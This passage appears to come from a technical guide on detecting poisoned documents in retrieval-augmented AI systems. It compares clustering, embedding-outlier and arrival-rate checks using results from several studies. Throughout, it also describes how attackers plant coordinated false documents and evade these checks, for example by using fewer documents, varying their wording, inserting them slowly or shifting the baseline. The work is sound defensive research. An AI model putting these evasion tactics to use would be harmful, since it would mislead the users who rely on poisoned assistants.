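A poisoned document must be close to the question to reach the model. If two documents each have a cosine similarity of $c$ with the question, their similarity with each other is at least $2c^2-1$, which is 0.62 for $c = 0.9$. The same minimum applies to harmless documents that match the question equally well, so closeness to the question doesn't distinguish poisoned documents from harmless ones.

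Five poisoned documents written to support the same answer to one question are closer together in embedding space than genuine documents on the same topic, because they contain little else. Genuine documents about laptop returns might include a policy page, a complaint about a courier and a manager's notes on a bad month, each of which also covers different subjects.

*BiRD* (Gao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why poisoned documents cluster. Attackers move each document's embedding towards the question, but they limit their changes so that the text doesn't look tampered with. The poisoned documents therefore approach the question along similar paths and end up in the same small region. Harmless documents stay scattered because they come from many sources and cover many subjects. Gao and colleagues also used each retrieved document as a search query. When that document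 was poisoned, the other poisoned documents tended to appear at the top of the results.

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, measured how tight the groups are. They ran three attacks on three datasets, with 100 questions for each combination, and compared the documents that the retriever returned. In 896 of the 900 cases, the poisoned documents were closer to one another, on average, than to the harmless ones. In 862 cases, a clustering algorithm put all the poisoned documents in a single cluster. The average distances on Natural Questions were:

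| Attack | Between poisoned documents | Between harmless documents | From poisoned to harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| POISONCRAFT | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.78 |

A distance of 0.38 corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.93, and 0.68 to about 0.77. In the white-box attack, the attacker uses the retriever's parameters to adjust each text towards the question. The black-box attack makes no such adjustment, yet its groups are tighter. POISONCRAFT, which builds its texts from a fixed template, has the tightest groups. Shared wording therefore seems to matter more than the shared path that Gao and colleagues describe. All four exceptions among the 900 cases came from the white-box attack on MS-MARCO.

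These measurements compare documents retrieved for one question. A check at ingestion runs without a question, so it must find the poisoned group among all the groups in the corpus, many of which are harmless.

### How CleanBase finds groups

CleanBase is the method that Jin and colleagues compared with the text scanners PromptGuard and DataSentinel. It has three steps:

1. Embed every document and link it to the 10 documents with the most similar embeddings.
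2. Calculate a threshold from a random half of the links, and delete every link whose similarity does not exceed it.
3. Find every group of three or more documents in which each document has a link to all the others, and flag all of its members.

The threshold is

$$\tau=\mu+z\cdot\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the mean similarity of the sampled links, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $z$ is 2.5. If the similarities followed a bell curve, about 0.6% of the links would survive.

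Suppose the links in a company's corpus have a mean similarity of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The threshold is then 0.70 + 2.5 × 0.06 = 0.85. Six of the documents have these similarities, with those above the threshold in bold:

| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ticket, "90 days to return a laptop" | **0.93** | **0.91** | **0.86** | 0.78 | 0.31 |
| B: second ticket, same claim | | **0.89** | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
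| C: third ticket, same claim | | | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.28 |
| D: refund policy | | | | **0.95** | 0.33 |
| E: last year's refund policy | | | | | 0.35 |
| F: parking rules | | | | | |

This example assumes that each bold pair is also among the 10 nearest for at least one of its two documents. The three tickets are all linked to one another, so CleanBase flags them. The refund policy is linked to ticket A and to last year's version, but those two are not linked to each other, so neither version of the policy belongs to a fully linked group of three. The parking rules have no links left.

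The mean and standard deviation must come from far more than six documents. In any set of numbers, at most $1/(1+2.5^2)$, or about 14%, can lie 2.5 or more standard deviations above the mean. Six documents have 15 possible links, so at most two could pass, but a group of three needs three links.

An ingestion pipeline would also have to recheck documents it has already admitted. If the tickets arrive one at a time, the first two pass because no group exists yet. The third completes the group, and the gate should then quarantine all three. Jin and colleagues tested CleanBase on finished corpora, where this problem doesn't arise.

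### What the error bounds say

Jin and colleagues prove upper bounds on both error rates. The bound on false positives depends mainly on how often two unrelated documents pass the threshold. It also rises with the number of neighbours per document and the number of poisoned documents, because both give a harmless document more chances to join a group. A document with 10 neighbours has 45 pairs of neighbours, and a link between any pair completes a group of three. If 1% of unrelated pairs passed the threshold, this part of the bound alone would allow a false positive rate of 36%.

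The bound on misses depends mainly on how often two poisoned documents for the same question are linked. A group of three needs three links, so the bound uses this probability cubed. If 90% of such pairs are linked, the bound is at least 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. If 99% are linked, it is at least 3%. The real miss rate may be well below the bound, since five poisoned documents can form several different groups of three.

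Neither bound guarantees protection against a particular attacker, who decides how many documents to plant and how similar to make them. The proofs also cover a stricter version of CleanBase, which links two documents only if each is among the other's 10 nearest. The standard version requires only one to be among the other's 10 nearest. The standard version is preferable because, averaged over nine attacks, the stricter one missed about twice as many poisoned documents (13.4% versus 6.6%) and wrongly flagged only slightly fewer harmless ones (1.5% versus 1.9%).

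### Results on six corpora

The table gives CleanBase's results against both versions of PoisonedRAG. The false positive rates are for the black-box version, and the rates for the white-box version are nearly the same.

| Corpus | Harmless flagged | Black-box missed | Black-box attack success, before and after | White-box missed | White-box attack success, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
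| Natural Questions | 1.8% | 9.6% | 88% → 12% | 72.6% | 91% → 73% |
| HotpotQA | 4.0% | 1.0% | 97% → 6% | 23.8% | 94% → 28% |
| FiQA | 0.8% | 4.4% | 45% → 13% | 38.2% | 52% → 25% |
| ArguAna | 1.1% | 6.0% | 10% → 6% | 0.2% | 14% → 6% |
| SciFact | 0.1% | 0.0% | 48% → 7% | 4.4% | 62% → 15% |
| FEVER | 3.4% | 13.0% | 28% → 6% | 66.0% | 37% → 30% |
| Average | 1.9% | 5.7% | 53% → 8% | 34.2% | 58% → 30% |

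CleanBase did much better against the black-box attack than either text scanner, and it doesn't depend on finding a command in the text. It also missed at most 2% of the documents in each of the five attacks that used explicit commands.

Cleaning is much less effective against the white-box attack. Jin and colleagues explain that this attack adjusts each document towards the question separately, with nothing to keep the documents alike. On Natural Questions, poisoned documents still made up 71% of those retrieved after cleaning.

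Even a low false positive rate can produce many false flags in a large corpus. On Natural Questions, a rate of 1.8% means that about 48,000 harmless documents are flagged, along with roughly 450 poisoned ones from the black-box attack. Fewer than one flag in 100 is therefore correct, so a flag alone doesn't justify deleting a document.

When Jin and colleagues removed everything that CleanBase flagged, the share of relevant documents retrieved for ordinary questions barely changed, falling from 53.9% to 53.6%. For questions written from wrongly flagged documents, the retriever found the source document 85% of the time, down from 94%. PromptGuard had wrongly flagged most of those documents, so the drop probably understates the loss for documents that CleanBase itself removes.

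CleanBase is fast because it doesn't run a language model on each text to judge it. It took one minute on FiQA, far less than either text scanner. It spent most of that minute finding each document's neighbours.

### What the results depend on

To find out which parts of CleanBase matter, Jin and colleagues changed one at a time and repeated the test with black-box PoisonedRAG.

| Version | Natural Questions: harmless flagged | Natural Questions: poisoned missed | FiQA: harmless flagged | FiQA: poisoned missed |
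|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1.8% | 9.6% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| No threshold | 99.5% | 0.0% | 99.7% | 0.0% |
| No limit of 10 neighbours | Too slow to finish | Too slow to finish | 25.6% | 0.4% |
| Contriever embeddings | 2.6% | 41.6% | 3.0% | 0.0% |
| ANCE embeddings | 0.6% | 92.6% | 0.3% | 25.8% |
| Euclidean distance | 1.8% | 31.6% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| Dot product | 3.3% | 91.4% | 1.8% | 86.2% |

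Without the threshold, CleanBase flags almost everything, because a document's nearest neighbours are usually neighbours of one another too. Without the limit of 10 neighbours, the graph for Natural Questions had 2.34 billion links, too many to search for groups. That version also used a higher threshold, so its result on FiQA doesn't show the effect of removing the limit alone.

The choice of embedding model also affects how many poisoned documents the check misses. The standard version uses a form of Contriever further trained on MS-MARCO, and the original Contriever missed four times as many poisoned documents on Natural Questions. ANCE, another common retrieval model, missed 92.6%. A company that reuses the embeddings in its search index could therefore have a check that catches very little but appears to work because its false positive rate is low. It should first test the check by writing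 groups of texts that make the same false claim, adding them to a copy of the corpus and counting how many are flagged.

Unlike cosine similarity, the dot product depends on the length of the embeddings as well as their direction. Many search systems rank by dot product, so a team has to check which measure its detector has taken from the search system.

Using more neighbours per document reduces misses but increases false positives, and a higher $z$ does the reverse. CleanBase uses one threshold for the whole corpus, though some kinds of document are naturally more alike than others. Jiao and colleagues' results for their own defence, GuardRAG, suggest that this is a weakness. GuardRAG groups the passages retrieved for each question and removes the most suspicious group. With a fixed distance limit of 0.5, it removed 63% to 67% of the poisoned passages, depending on the dataset. With a limit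 calculated for each question, it removed 95% to 100%, but also 3% to 10% of the harmless ones. At ingestion, the nearest equivalent would be a separate threshold for each source, so that documents such as tickets or contracts are compared with others of their kind. Nobody seems to have tested this for CleanBase.

### Harmless groups

In the six-document example, CleanBase leaves the two versions of the refund policy unflagged only because there are just two. A third yearly version would probably complete a group, and CleanBase would flag all three. Companies routinely produce such groups, such as contracts from one template, weekly status reports, product pages that differ only in the model number, and dozens of tickets about the same outage. None of the six test corpora is a company wiki or a helpdesk, so the false positive rate for either may be higher than 1.9%.

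Jin and colleagues attribute the small loss in retrieval to redundancy, since other documents often contain the same facts as the ones removed. But CleanBase removes every member of a group. If it removes all three versions of the refund policy, the remaining documents may not contain the same facts.

Jiao and colleagues tested harmless repetition at question time, with no attack under way. When they added near-identical copies of correct passages, accuracy stayed at 90%, because GuardRAG first keeps only one of any passages with a similarity of at least 0.98. When they added correct passages that said the same thing in different words, accuracy fell to 72%, because those passages were too different for GuardRAG to treat as copies but similar enough to form a suspicious group.

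Removing near-copies first would also help at ingestion, as long as the software keeps the right copy. Patil's tax example showed that a passage with one false amount can look like a near-copy of the original, and a rule that keeps the newest copy would discard the genuine passage. The software should instead keep the copy from the most trusted source, and it shouldn't merge passages whose numbers differ until somebody has looked at them.

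A suspicious group can also contain genuine passages alongside poisoned ones. For a question in GuardRAG's tests about which county Macungie, Pennsylvania, is in, the retriever returned five poisoned passages naming Montgomery County and four genuine ones naming Lehigh County. All nine ended up in one cluster, which GuardRAG removed. The model still gave the right answer, presumably because it already knew it, but it wouldn't already know one company's refund period. A reviewer of a flagged group should therefore check whether its passages disagree before removing them all.

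### Attackers who avoid forming a group

CleanBase flags only groups of at least three documents. On FiQA, with no defence in place, reducing the number of poisoned documents per question from five to two cut the attack's success rate from 42% to 29%. An attacker can therefore evade CleanBase by using two documents per question, at the loss of about a third of the successes.

Jin and colleagues also tested attackers who plant several documents but make them less alike. When the attacker knew how CleanBase works but not its settings, CleanBase missed 20.3% of the poisoned documents on average, and the attack succeeded 20% of the time. When the attacker knew everything about both the detector and the retriever, CleanBase missed 96.1% of the poisoned documents and reduced the attack's success rate only from 38.7% to 37.3%.

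An attacker who varies the documents has to give up some of their similarity to the question. With no defence, this reduced the fully informed attacker's average success rate from 48.8% to 38.7%. Against CleanBase, the disguised attack succeeded less often than the ordinary white-box attack on Natural Questions (57% versus 73%) but more often on HotpotQA (77% versus 28%). Whether disguise helps therefore depends on the corpus, and an attacker who can measure this will choose accordingly.

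In these tests, the detector and the retriever used the same embedding model. CleanBase also works with a separate model, which a company could keep secret. Documents that are far apart in one model's embedding space might still be close together in another's, but Jin and colleagues did not measure how much protection a separate model gives.

GuardRAG held up better against an attacker who knew how it worked, still removing 72% of the poisoned passages and cutting the attack's success rate from 77% to 23%. The two results aren't strictly comparable, because the attackers used different methods to vary their texts. But GuardRAG has the advantage of comparing only about ten passages on one subject, so a group can stand out among them without being unusual in the whole corpus.

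In *CamoDocs*, Jung, Zheng and colleagues (2026) showed that even attackers with no access to the retriever can produce poisoned documents that don't cluster and still mislead the model.

### Comparing documents with a centre

CleanBase compares documents with their neighbours. Two simpler methods compare each document with an average, and they look for opposite things:

| Method | Flags a document when | Likely false positives |
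|---|---|---|
| Distance from the corpus centre | It is far from the average of all documents | Pages on rare subjects |
| k-means filter | It is very close to the average of its cluster | Typical pages on common subjects |

Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, tested the first. The software averages all the embeddings in the corpus to find its centre, $\bar{e}$, and gives each document $d$ with embedding $e_d$ the score

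$$a(d)=1-\cos(e_d,\bar{e})$$

A document whose embedding points in the same direction as the centre scores 0, and more unusual documents score higher. In principle, this could catch a single poisoned document, which CleanBase cannot do. But a support ticket with a false refund period is about as close to the centre as any other refund ticket, while the only page about parking may be far from it.

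*SeCon-RAG*, by Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), uses k-means to divide the corpus into a chosen number of clusters, assigning each document to the cluster with the nearest centre. It then flags documents that lie too close to their cluster's centre, on the premise that planted texts with similar wording lie close together around a point.

This works best when the clusters are small. If a cluster contains 10,000 documents, five poisoned ones hardly move its centre, and the documents nearest the centre will mostly be typical harmless pages. SeCon-RAG, by Si and colleagues, therefore removes a document only if both the k-means filter and a language model flag it. The language model lists the people and things each document mentions, its purpose and the relations it describes, then compares the result with ten documents that the researchers have checked by hand.

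With the heaviest poisoning on HotpotQA, this combined filtering stage cut the attack success rate from 25% to 8% when added to the rest of the system. A later check, which runs after the user asks a question, contributed more, since removing it raised the rate from 8% to 56%. The second opinion also gives up the main advantage of working with embeddings, because a language model has to read the documents.

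Jung and colleagues measured how much damage aggressive cluster filtering can do. They tested TrustRAG (unrelated to the ledger system of the same name), a question-time defence that combines k-means with a check against the model's own knowledge. On questions about fictional events, which the model could answer only from documents, TrustRAG removed 91% of the retrieved documents. With no attack under way, the share of correct answers fell from 29% to 6%. Part of this loss may come from the knowledge check, because the model's own knowledge doesn't cover fictional events.

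### Why specialised corpora are harder

Thornton ran the same detectors on 96,561 Wikipedia articles and on 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site for computer security. The planted texts were about bypassing a login, extracting data from a database and overriding a model's instructions. The table gives each detector's best F1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Detector | Wikipedia | Security Stack Exchange |
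|---|---|---|
| Distance from the corpus centre | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Rare words | 0.400 | 0.010 |

Both F1 scores for distance are low. If the detector caught every poisoned document, an F1 of 0.182 would mean that nine in ten flags were false, and an F1 of 0.014 would mean that more than 99 in 100 were false.

The gap between the corpora exists because a text about bypassing a login is unusual among encyclopedia articles but ordinary among security posts. The specialised corpus already contains the attacker's vocabulary, so neither the text's words nor the position of its embedding makes it stand out. The same should apply to a false dose in a medical corpus or a false deadline in a legal one. Thornton used small samples and calls these results exploratory. He also lists a "clustering" detector, which fell from 0.182 to 0.003, but it looks for documents that the retriever often returns together,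 so its failure is weak evidence about CleanBase.

A narrow corpus could also cause trouble for CleanBase. If all the documents are alike, the average link is already strong and the threshold rises. With a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the threshold would be 0.975, and the three tickets in the earlier example would pass unnoticed. The tests so far don't show this happening. SciFact, a collection of scientific abstracts, is as specialised as any of the six corpora, and CleanBase did best there, flagging 0.1% of harmless documents and missing no black-box poison. But although the abstracts share a vocabulary, each reports a different study, so a collection of incident reports written to one template would be a harder test.

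Evidence from working organisations is scarce. Källman and Sjödahl (2026), in *Vectorising Tabular Data for RAG and Vector Database Validation*, used documents from Swedish public bodies, prepared for an assistant for public-sector staff. They planted prompt injections and hate speech, then tried two general methods for finding unusual embeddings. HDBSCAN identifies dense regions and treats documents outside them as outliers. Isolation Forest splits the data at random and flags documents that end up alone after few splits.

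Running text classifiers on every document gave the best detection, with an F1 of 0.592 for injected instructions in Swedish government documents. Using the outlier methods first to choose which documents to classify saved time but caught less, because poisoned documents that looked ordinary in embedding space were never passed to the classifiers. At ingestion, the time saved is rarely worth that loss, so a company should run the embedding check alongside its text scanner rather than before it.

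## Detecting a sudden convergence of new documents on one topic

A company that publishes a new version of its refund policy each year builds a group of near-identical documents over time. An attacker with five helpdesk accounts can build a similar group in an afternoon. CleanBase compares the documents' embeddings and does not use their dates, so it could flag either group. The ingestion times in the provenance records make the two groups easy to tell apart.

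To detect a sudden convergence, a monitor needs a baseline for the number of new documents that arrive on each topic. Fifty new documents a day about late deliveries may be ordinary for a large retailer, while five in one day about the warranty on a discontinued printer would be odd.

### How the monitor works

1. Divide embedding space into regions that each cover roughly one topic.
2. Use past ingestion times to calculate how many documents normally arrive in each region.
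3. Count the arrivals in each region over a sliding window, such as the last 24 hours.
4. Raise an alarm when the count would be very unlikely at the region's normal rate.
5. Look up the authors, accounts and write paths of the documents behind the alarm.

Researchers who study political debate and news have developed methods for the early steps, though not for security. Ma and Nyarko (2025), in *Identifying Emerging Concepts in Large Corpora*, looked for new ideas in US Senate speeches. Their software projects the embeddings onto a two-dimensional map, divides the map into a 400 by 400 grid and counts the sentences in each cell for each period. It adjusts the new counts for total volume, then subtracts the highest count each cell reached in earlier periods. Areas that are still dense are candidates for new concepts.

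Ma and Nyarko tested the method by planting sentences with new word meanings among old newspaper and magazine texts. The method found these sentences more accurately than two clustering methods did, and its lead was largest when few were planted. This is encouraging because groups of poisoned documents are also small.

A security monitor would have to place each new document on an existing map, whereas Ma and Nyarko drew theirs from all the sentences, including the latest ones. It would also have to subtract something lower than the highest earlier count, because one busy week in the past would hide an attacker's later burst of the same size.

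Online clustering adjusts the regions as documents arrive instead of using a fixed grid. Vykhopen, Skorik and colleagues (2026), in *Online Density-Based Clustering for Real-Time Narrative Evolution Monitoring*, compared several such methods on a stream of about 17,000 documents a day, made up of Ukrainian news, Telegram posts and comments. The best of them, DenStream, keeps a running summary of many small groups. A new document joins a nearby group or starts a provisional one, and a group's weight fades unless more documents join it.

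DenStream took under four seconds to train and under two seconds to assign documents to clusters, so speed is unlikely to be a problem. Three annotators accepted 84% of its news narratives as correct, compared with 78% for HDBSCAN, which starts from scratch each day. The evaluation covered a single day, and Vykhopen and colleagues warn that DenStream may merge separate narratives into one cluster. A merged cluster would have a higher normal rate of new documents, so a monitor would be less likely to detect a few planted ones.

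### Busy regions and quiet regions

If documents arrive independently of one another at a steady average rate, the number in a window follows a Poisson distribution. The probability of at least $k$ arrivals is

$$P(N\ge k)=1-\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{e^{-\lambda}\lambda^{i}}{i!}$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that normally arrive in the window.

Suppose two documents about laptop returns normally arrive each day, and an attacker adds five more, making seven. Seven or more genuine documents would arrive on only about 0.45% of days. But if an organisation set its alarm at seven and monitored 5,000 embedding regions with the same arrival rate, it would get about 23 false alarms a day.

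A region that averages 0.02 documents a day, or one every 50 days, has about a 1 in 38 billion chance of receiving five in one day. Even with 5,000 such regions, a false alarm would occur about once in 21,000 years.

The busy region has a further problem. Genuine arrivals vary, so five extra documents don't always bring the total to seven. Raising the limit reduces the false alarms, but it also lets more attacks through:

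| Alarm when a busy region gets | False alarms across 5,000 regions | Chance of catching five extra documents |
|---|---|---|
| 7 documents in a day | 23 a day | 59% |
| 9 documents in a day | 1.2 a day | 14% |
| 11 documents in a day | One every 24 days | 1.7% |

In the quiet regions, an alarm set to go off at three documents would catch the attack every time and give one false alarm about every five months. The monitor therefore protects obscure topics much better than popular ones. Fake tickets about an invented fault in a discontinued printer would probably set it off, but ones that misstate the refund period for laptops could go unnoticed among the many genuine tickets on that topic.

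Smaller regions help up to a point. If the organisation splits each busy region into ten, each part gets 0.2 documents a day, and an alarm set at five documents gives one false alarm about every nine days across all 50,000 parts. However, a boundary may split the planted group into three documents and two. Lowering the threshold to three would catch that group but cause 57 false alarms a day. It seems better to count recent arrivals within a set distance of each new document, so that every document is at the centre of its own region.

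A simpler rule would raise the alarm when arrivals reach a fixed multiple of the normal rate. Wu and Yang (2026), in *Submitted and Diagnostic Analysis of Full-Text Temporal Retrieval for LongEval-Sci*, use such a rule for a search system over scientific papers. An index update is due when a week's arrivals exceed three times the average of the first four weeks. The rule is meant for maintenance, not security, and it counts arrivals across the whole collection instead of in separate regions. Over nine months of 2025, eight updates came due under this rule and a second one for outdated indexes, seven of them because of arrival rates alone, so scientific publishing evidently produces bursts even without an attack.

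A limit set at a fixed multiple of the normal rate works badly for single regions. If the multiple is three, a region that normally receives two documents a day gets a limit of seven, the same as in the table. A region that receives 0.02 a day exceeds its limit with one document, so 5,000 such regions would raise about 99 alarms a day. In a region that receives 200 a day, an attacker could add hundreds of documents without raising an alarm. A limit based on probability adapts to each region, provided that the estimated rate is sound. A region with no arrivals in the past 100 days shouldn't get a rate of zero, because its next document would then count as impossible.

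### Uploads, launches and breaking news

The Poisson formula assumes that one arrival doesn't make another more likely, but people upload documents in batches. If a manager adds 14 reports every Monday and nothing else reaches that region, the average is two a day. The formula puts the probability of 14 or more arriving in one day at about 1 in 34 million, even though this happens every Monday.

A team can detect this problem by comparing the variance of the daily counts with their mean. The two are equal in a Poisson distribution, whereas the manager's reports have a mean of 2 and a variance of 24. For such regions, the team could compare each Monday with earlier Mondays, or set the limit from the region's past counts. It could also count all documents that one account uploads together as a single arrival. That would hide an attacker who plants all five documents in one upload, so the monitor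 should keep the ordinary count as well.

Product launches cause bursts that data from past Mondays won't predict. On the day a new laptop goes on sale, dozens of tickets may land in a region that was empty the week before. Outages and breaking news have the same effect. The monitor will flag nearly all of these events, and better statistics won't remove the alarms because the documents really have converged.

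Provenance records can help a reviewer distinguish a genuine surge of tickets from a planted one. After a laptop launch, tickets should come mostly from customers who bought the laptop, many of them with older accounts and tickets about other things. They will describe different problems and sometimes contradict each other. Five tickets from accounts opened the same week, all giving the same refund period, are more suspicious. This evidence isn't conclusive, since an attacker can steal old accounts and an honest customer may open a new one just to report a fault. But the reviewer can judge the tickets as a group, which is much quicker than reading 40 separately flagged tickets.

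Switching off the alarm for a topic during an expected burst, such as a product launch, would give attackers a good opportunity to plant false documents, because few genuine ones about the product exist yet to compete with them. It is safer for the launch team to register its own pages in advance while the alarm stays on for tickets and web pages. Breaking news is harder to handle, because nobody can register it beforehand and a news assistant is of little use if it waits for a reviewer.

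Some bursts come from the company's own software. Connecting an old wiki, for example, may bring in 50,000 pages overnight. The team should run a cluster check on that first load but leave it out of the rate calculation, because it doesn't reflect how quickly documents normally arrive.

### Slow insertion and a shifting baseline

An attacker can also avoid a burst by spreading documents out over time. One extra document a day raises the busy region's daily average from two arrivals to three, and an alarm set at seven has only about an 8% chance of catching the attacker within five days. Counting arrivals over a five-day window doesn't help much, because the window would contain about 15 documents instead of 10, and genuine arrivals alone reach 15 in about one window in twelve.

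Longer windows work well in the quiet region. Only 0.1 documents normally arrive there in five days, so five would still be extraordinary. Even over a month, the probability of five genuine arrivals is about 0.04%, which means roughly two false alarms a month across 5,000 regions. A monitor should therefore run several windows at once, perhaps a day, a week and a month. Over a year, though, the region would get about seven genuine documents, and five more would no longer stand out. Spreading the documents out this much delays the attacker, and each planted document may meanwhile fail some other check or prompt a complaint.

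A more active attacker might change what counts as normal. If the monitor recalculates rates from the last four weeks, the attacker can first add a stream of harmless documents on a quiet topic, so that the false documents added later don't look like a sudden increase. *When Global Gating Is Enough* (Pathak and Sharma, 2026) proposes a slowly updated baseline to counter mass insertion and a monitor for documents converging on one region of the embedding space, but tests neither.

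Wu and Yang's baseline is fixed after the first four weeks, which would defeat this tactic, but it would soon become outdated in a growing company. A compromise is to use a long history, leave out documents in quarantine or under review, and limit how much any one account can contribute to the baseline. The harmless documents are also a burst, so the weekly or monthly window might catch them first.

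### Raji's lab test and two objections

Nobody seems to have published a security evaluation of a monitor that learns each region's arrival rate. The closest experiments check documents that arrive together for signs of coordination.

Amine Raji, who founded a security consultancy in Sweden according to the conference site Sched, ran a small document-poisoning experiment in March 2026. Raji discussed it with readers under the name aminerj in *Document poisoning in RAG systems*. Raji added three documents to a corpus of five, presenting a false financial figure of $8.3 million as an approved correction to the true one, $24.7 million. The answering model, a small open model called Qwen2.5-7B, gave the false figure 95% of the time, although the genuine document was also in its context.

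Checking the embeddings at ingestion cut the attack's success rate to 20%, while hardening the prompt cut it only to 85% and cleaning the text had no effect, according to daily.dev's *Document poisoning in RAG systems*, a summary of Raji's article. With all five of Raji's controls running, the attack still succeeded 10% of the time. The embedding check takes about 50 lines of Python and uses embeddings the system already produces.

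Raji acknowledges that a corpus of five documents is the best case for the attacker. It must also be close to the best case for the detector, since three similar documents stand out far more among eight than among thousands of tickets. The experiment supports the general idea of looking for coordinated documents, but it can't show how well learned arrival rates would work, because such a small corpus has no arrival history.

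A reader called nzach raised two objections. The first was that adding documents gets slower as the corpus grows if the software has to compare every new chunk with every stored chunk. A monitor with regions avoids most of this work because it compares a new document only with the centres of the regions. In *Coverage Is Not Containment*, Pathak and Sharma (2026) timed a check on documents that arrive together. It took 0.29 milliseconds per document, about a tenth of the time needed to insert the document into the index, and this time did not depend on the size of the corpus.

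The second, more serious objection is that genuine documents often overlap. In an example from nzach, a database holds every interview with the free-software campaigner Richard Stallman, and many legitimate chunks explain that Linux should be called GNU/Linux. Tracking arrival times partly addresses this objection. Interviews added over many years would not cause a burst, although loading the whole archive in one night would.

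How much genuine documents overlap depends on the collection. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) reports that only six of 1,478 human-written documents had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with another, and two of those six were empty. A helpdesk full of tickets about one outage would probably have many more. None of the paper's 588 planted documents exceeded 0.95, because they argued for one side in varied wording, so a check for near-copies at that threshold would have missed them all. Counting arrivals by topic might still catch them, since it doesn't require documents to be nearly identical.

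As an alternative, nzach suggested scanning the stored corpus continuously and giving groups of similar chunks to a language model, along with rules, such as one specifying where a genuine correction to financial results must appear. That rule could well have exposed Raji's false figure. But the assistant can retrieve a planted document until the scan reaches it.

### Attackers who adapt to the check

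Pathak and Sharma's experiment was much larger than Raji's and far less encouraging. They planted ten documents for each target question in a corpus of 100,000. With no check on groups of documents, the planted ones filled all ten retrieval slots, and the model repeated the false claim for 88% of the questions.

The first check measured how similar the documents in a batch were to one another. Its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless material, represented by genuine bulk uploads on a single topic. It caught every group that made no attempt to avoid detection, but missed the documents when the simulated attacker made them less alike. A second check tested whether the documents in a batch matched the same sample questions. With both checks running, the adapted attack still took an average of 4.5 of the ten places, and allowing a false positive rate of up to 10% did not help.

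Pathak and Sharma then trained a classifier on every batch measurement they could think of. At a false positive rate of 1%, it caught 4.2% of the attacks. It also flagged 3.8% of harmless uploads on equally obscure topics, so it could hardly distinguish the two.

The researchers conclude that filtering at ingestion cannot work against coordinated poisoning, which goes somewhat beyond their evidence. The classifier perfectly separated attacks from genuine uploads in their natural positions. It failed when the researchers moved the embeddings of real batches to the sort of obscure position that the attacks occupied. The experiment didn't measure how often a company's own uploads land in such positions, and the filter's usefulness depends heavily on that.

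Their proof also covers only checks that use the embeddings of documents arriving together and a set of sample questions. It explicitly excludes provenance, and its permitted inputs don't include a region's past arrival rate. Adding that rate would not solve the problem they found, because an honest upload on an obscure topic is just as improbable as a planted one, and both should set off the alarm. Telling them apart requires information about the accounts that uploaded the documents, or a reviewer who reads them.

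The experiment also revealed a problem with large databases, which spread their documents over several machines. If each machine checks only its own new documents, ten related documents sent to ten different machines will appear unrelated. The company therefore has to count new documents before distributing them.

Arrival dates are also useful after ingestion. Pathak and Sharma built a detector that runs at query time and looks for groups of recently added documents that only one question retrieves. This distinguishes their planted groups from documents on a real new topic, which people ask many different questions about. In a test with 300 attacks and 300 genuine new uploads, the detector caught every attack at a false positive rate of 1%. They expect it to do worse on popular topics, where genuine questions also retrieve planted documents, and when documents are inserted slowly and so no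 longer count as recent.

### Holding a group until someone has checked it

If the alarm goes off at the fifth ticket, the assistant may already have used the first four. The company can prevent this by keeping new documents out of retrieval until it has checked them, but this delays genuine news. Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Provisional Visibility*, tested a compromise in which a new document is retrievable at once but disappears after a deadline unless a check has approved it.

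They planted six poisoned documents among 600 newsgroup posts and simulated a checker with a long queue. The table gives the median number of times that a poisoned document appeared in the results:

| Policy for new documents | Poisoned results |
|---|---|
| No check | 49 |
| Retrievable until the checker rejects them | 34 |
| Retrievable for one second, then hidden until approved | 7 |
| Hidden until approved | 0 |

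Hiding every document until it was approved delayed harmless ones by 6.3 seconds. With the deadline, harmless documents were retrievable within three milliseconds, but the queue was so long that all of them became unretrievable before the checker reached them. Most could be retrieved again after about five seconds.

A human reviewer takes hours instead of seconds, so a deadline long enough for human review would expose users to a poisoned document for much longer. Hiding new support tickets for a day seems better, because few answers depend on a ticket from the same morning, and the monitor could count the whole day's arrivals before the assistant used any of them. A news assistant can't wait that long and may have to accept some exposure.

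The deadline also gives no protection once the checker has wrongly approved a document. In a replay of 300 admissions using a real detector's decisions, 38 poisoned documents got through this way and were still retrievable at the end. The detector had caught 125 of 128 poisoned documents of the kind it was tuned for, but only 4 of 64 written differently.

After a reviewer confirms an attack, the company has to decide how much to remove. Xu and colleagues compared removing everything from the source, everything in the same upload, and only the affected documents and any text derived from them. All three removed every poisoned document, but they also removed about 83%, 43% and 0% of the harmless ones, respectively. The narrowest removal requires the reviewer to know exactly which documents are bad. If five planted tickets arrive during a product launch, the reviewer has to read the other tickets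 that arrived with them, because removing the whole burst would also delete customers' genuine fault reports.

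## Single documents that cluster checks miss

An attacker who plants only one document is unlikely to set off an arrival alarm. CleanBase, the method from Jin and colleagues, will also miss the document, because it flags only groups of at least three. But one document can be enough to change an answer. It may be a hub, which appears in the results for many unrelated questions, or it may be written for a single question and change only that answer. Hubs are easier to find because the retriever returns them far more often than other documents.

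### Why hubs exist

Some hubs arise without any attacker. Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, generated 10,000 random points, listed the five nearest neighbours of each, and counted how many lists each point appeared in. The average count is always five. In three dimensions, most counts were fairly close to five, but in 100 dimensions a few points appeared in far more lists than the rest. The researchers found the same pattern in most of the 50 real data sets they examined, including text collections. Embeddings usually have hundreds of dimensions, so a retrieval corpus probably has hubs too.

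Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2026), in *GICDM*, explain this with Pythagoras's theorem. In a space with many dimensions, two random points lie almost at a right angle to each other as seen from the centre of the data, so

$$\lVert x-y\rVert^2\approx\lVert x\rVert^2+\lVert y\rVert^2$$

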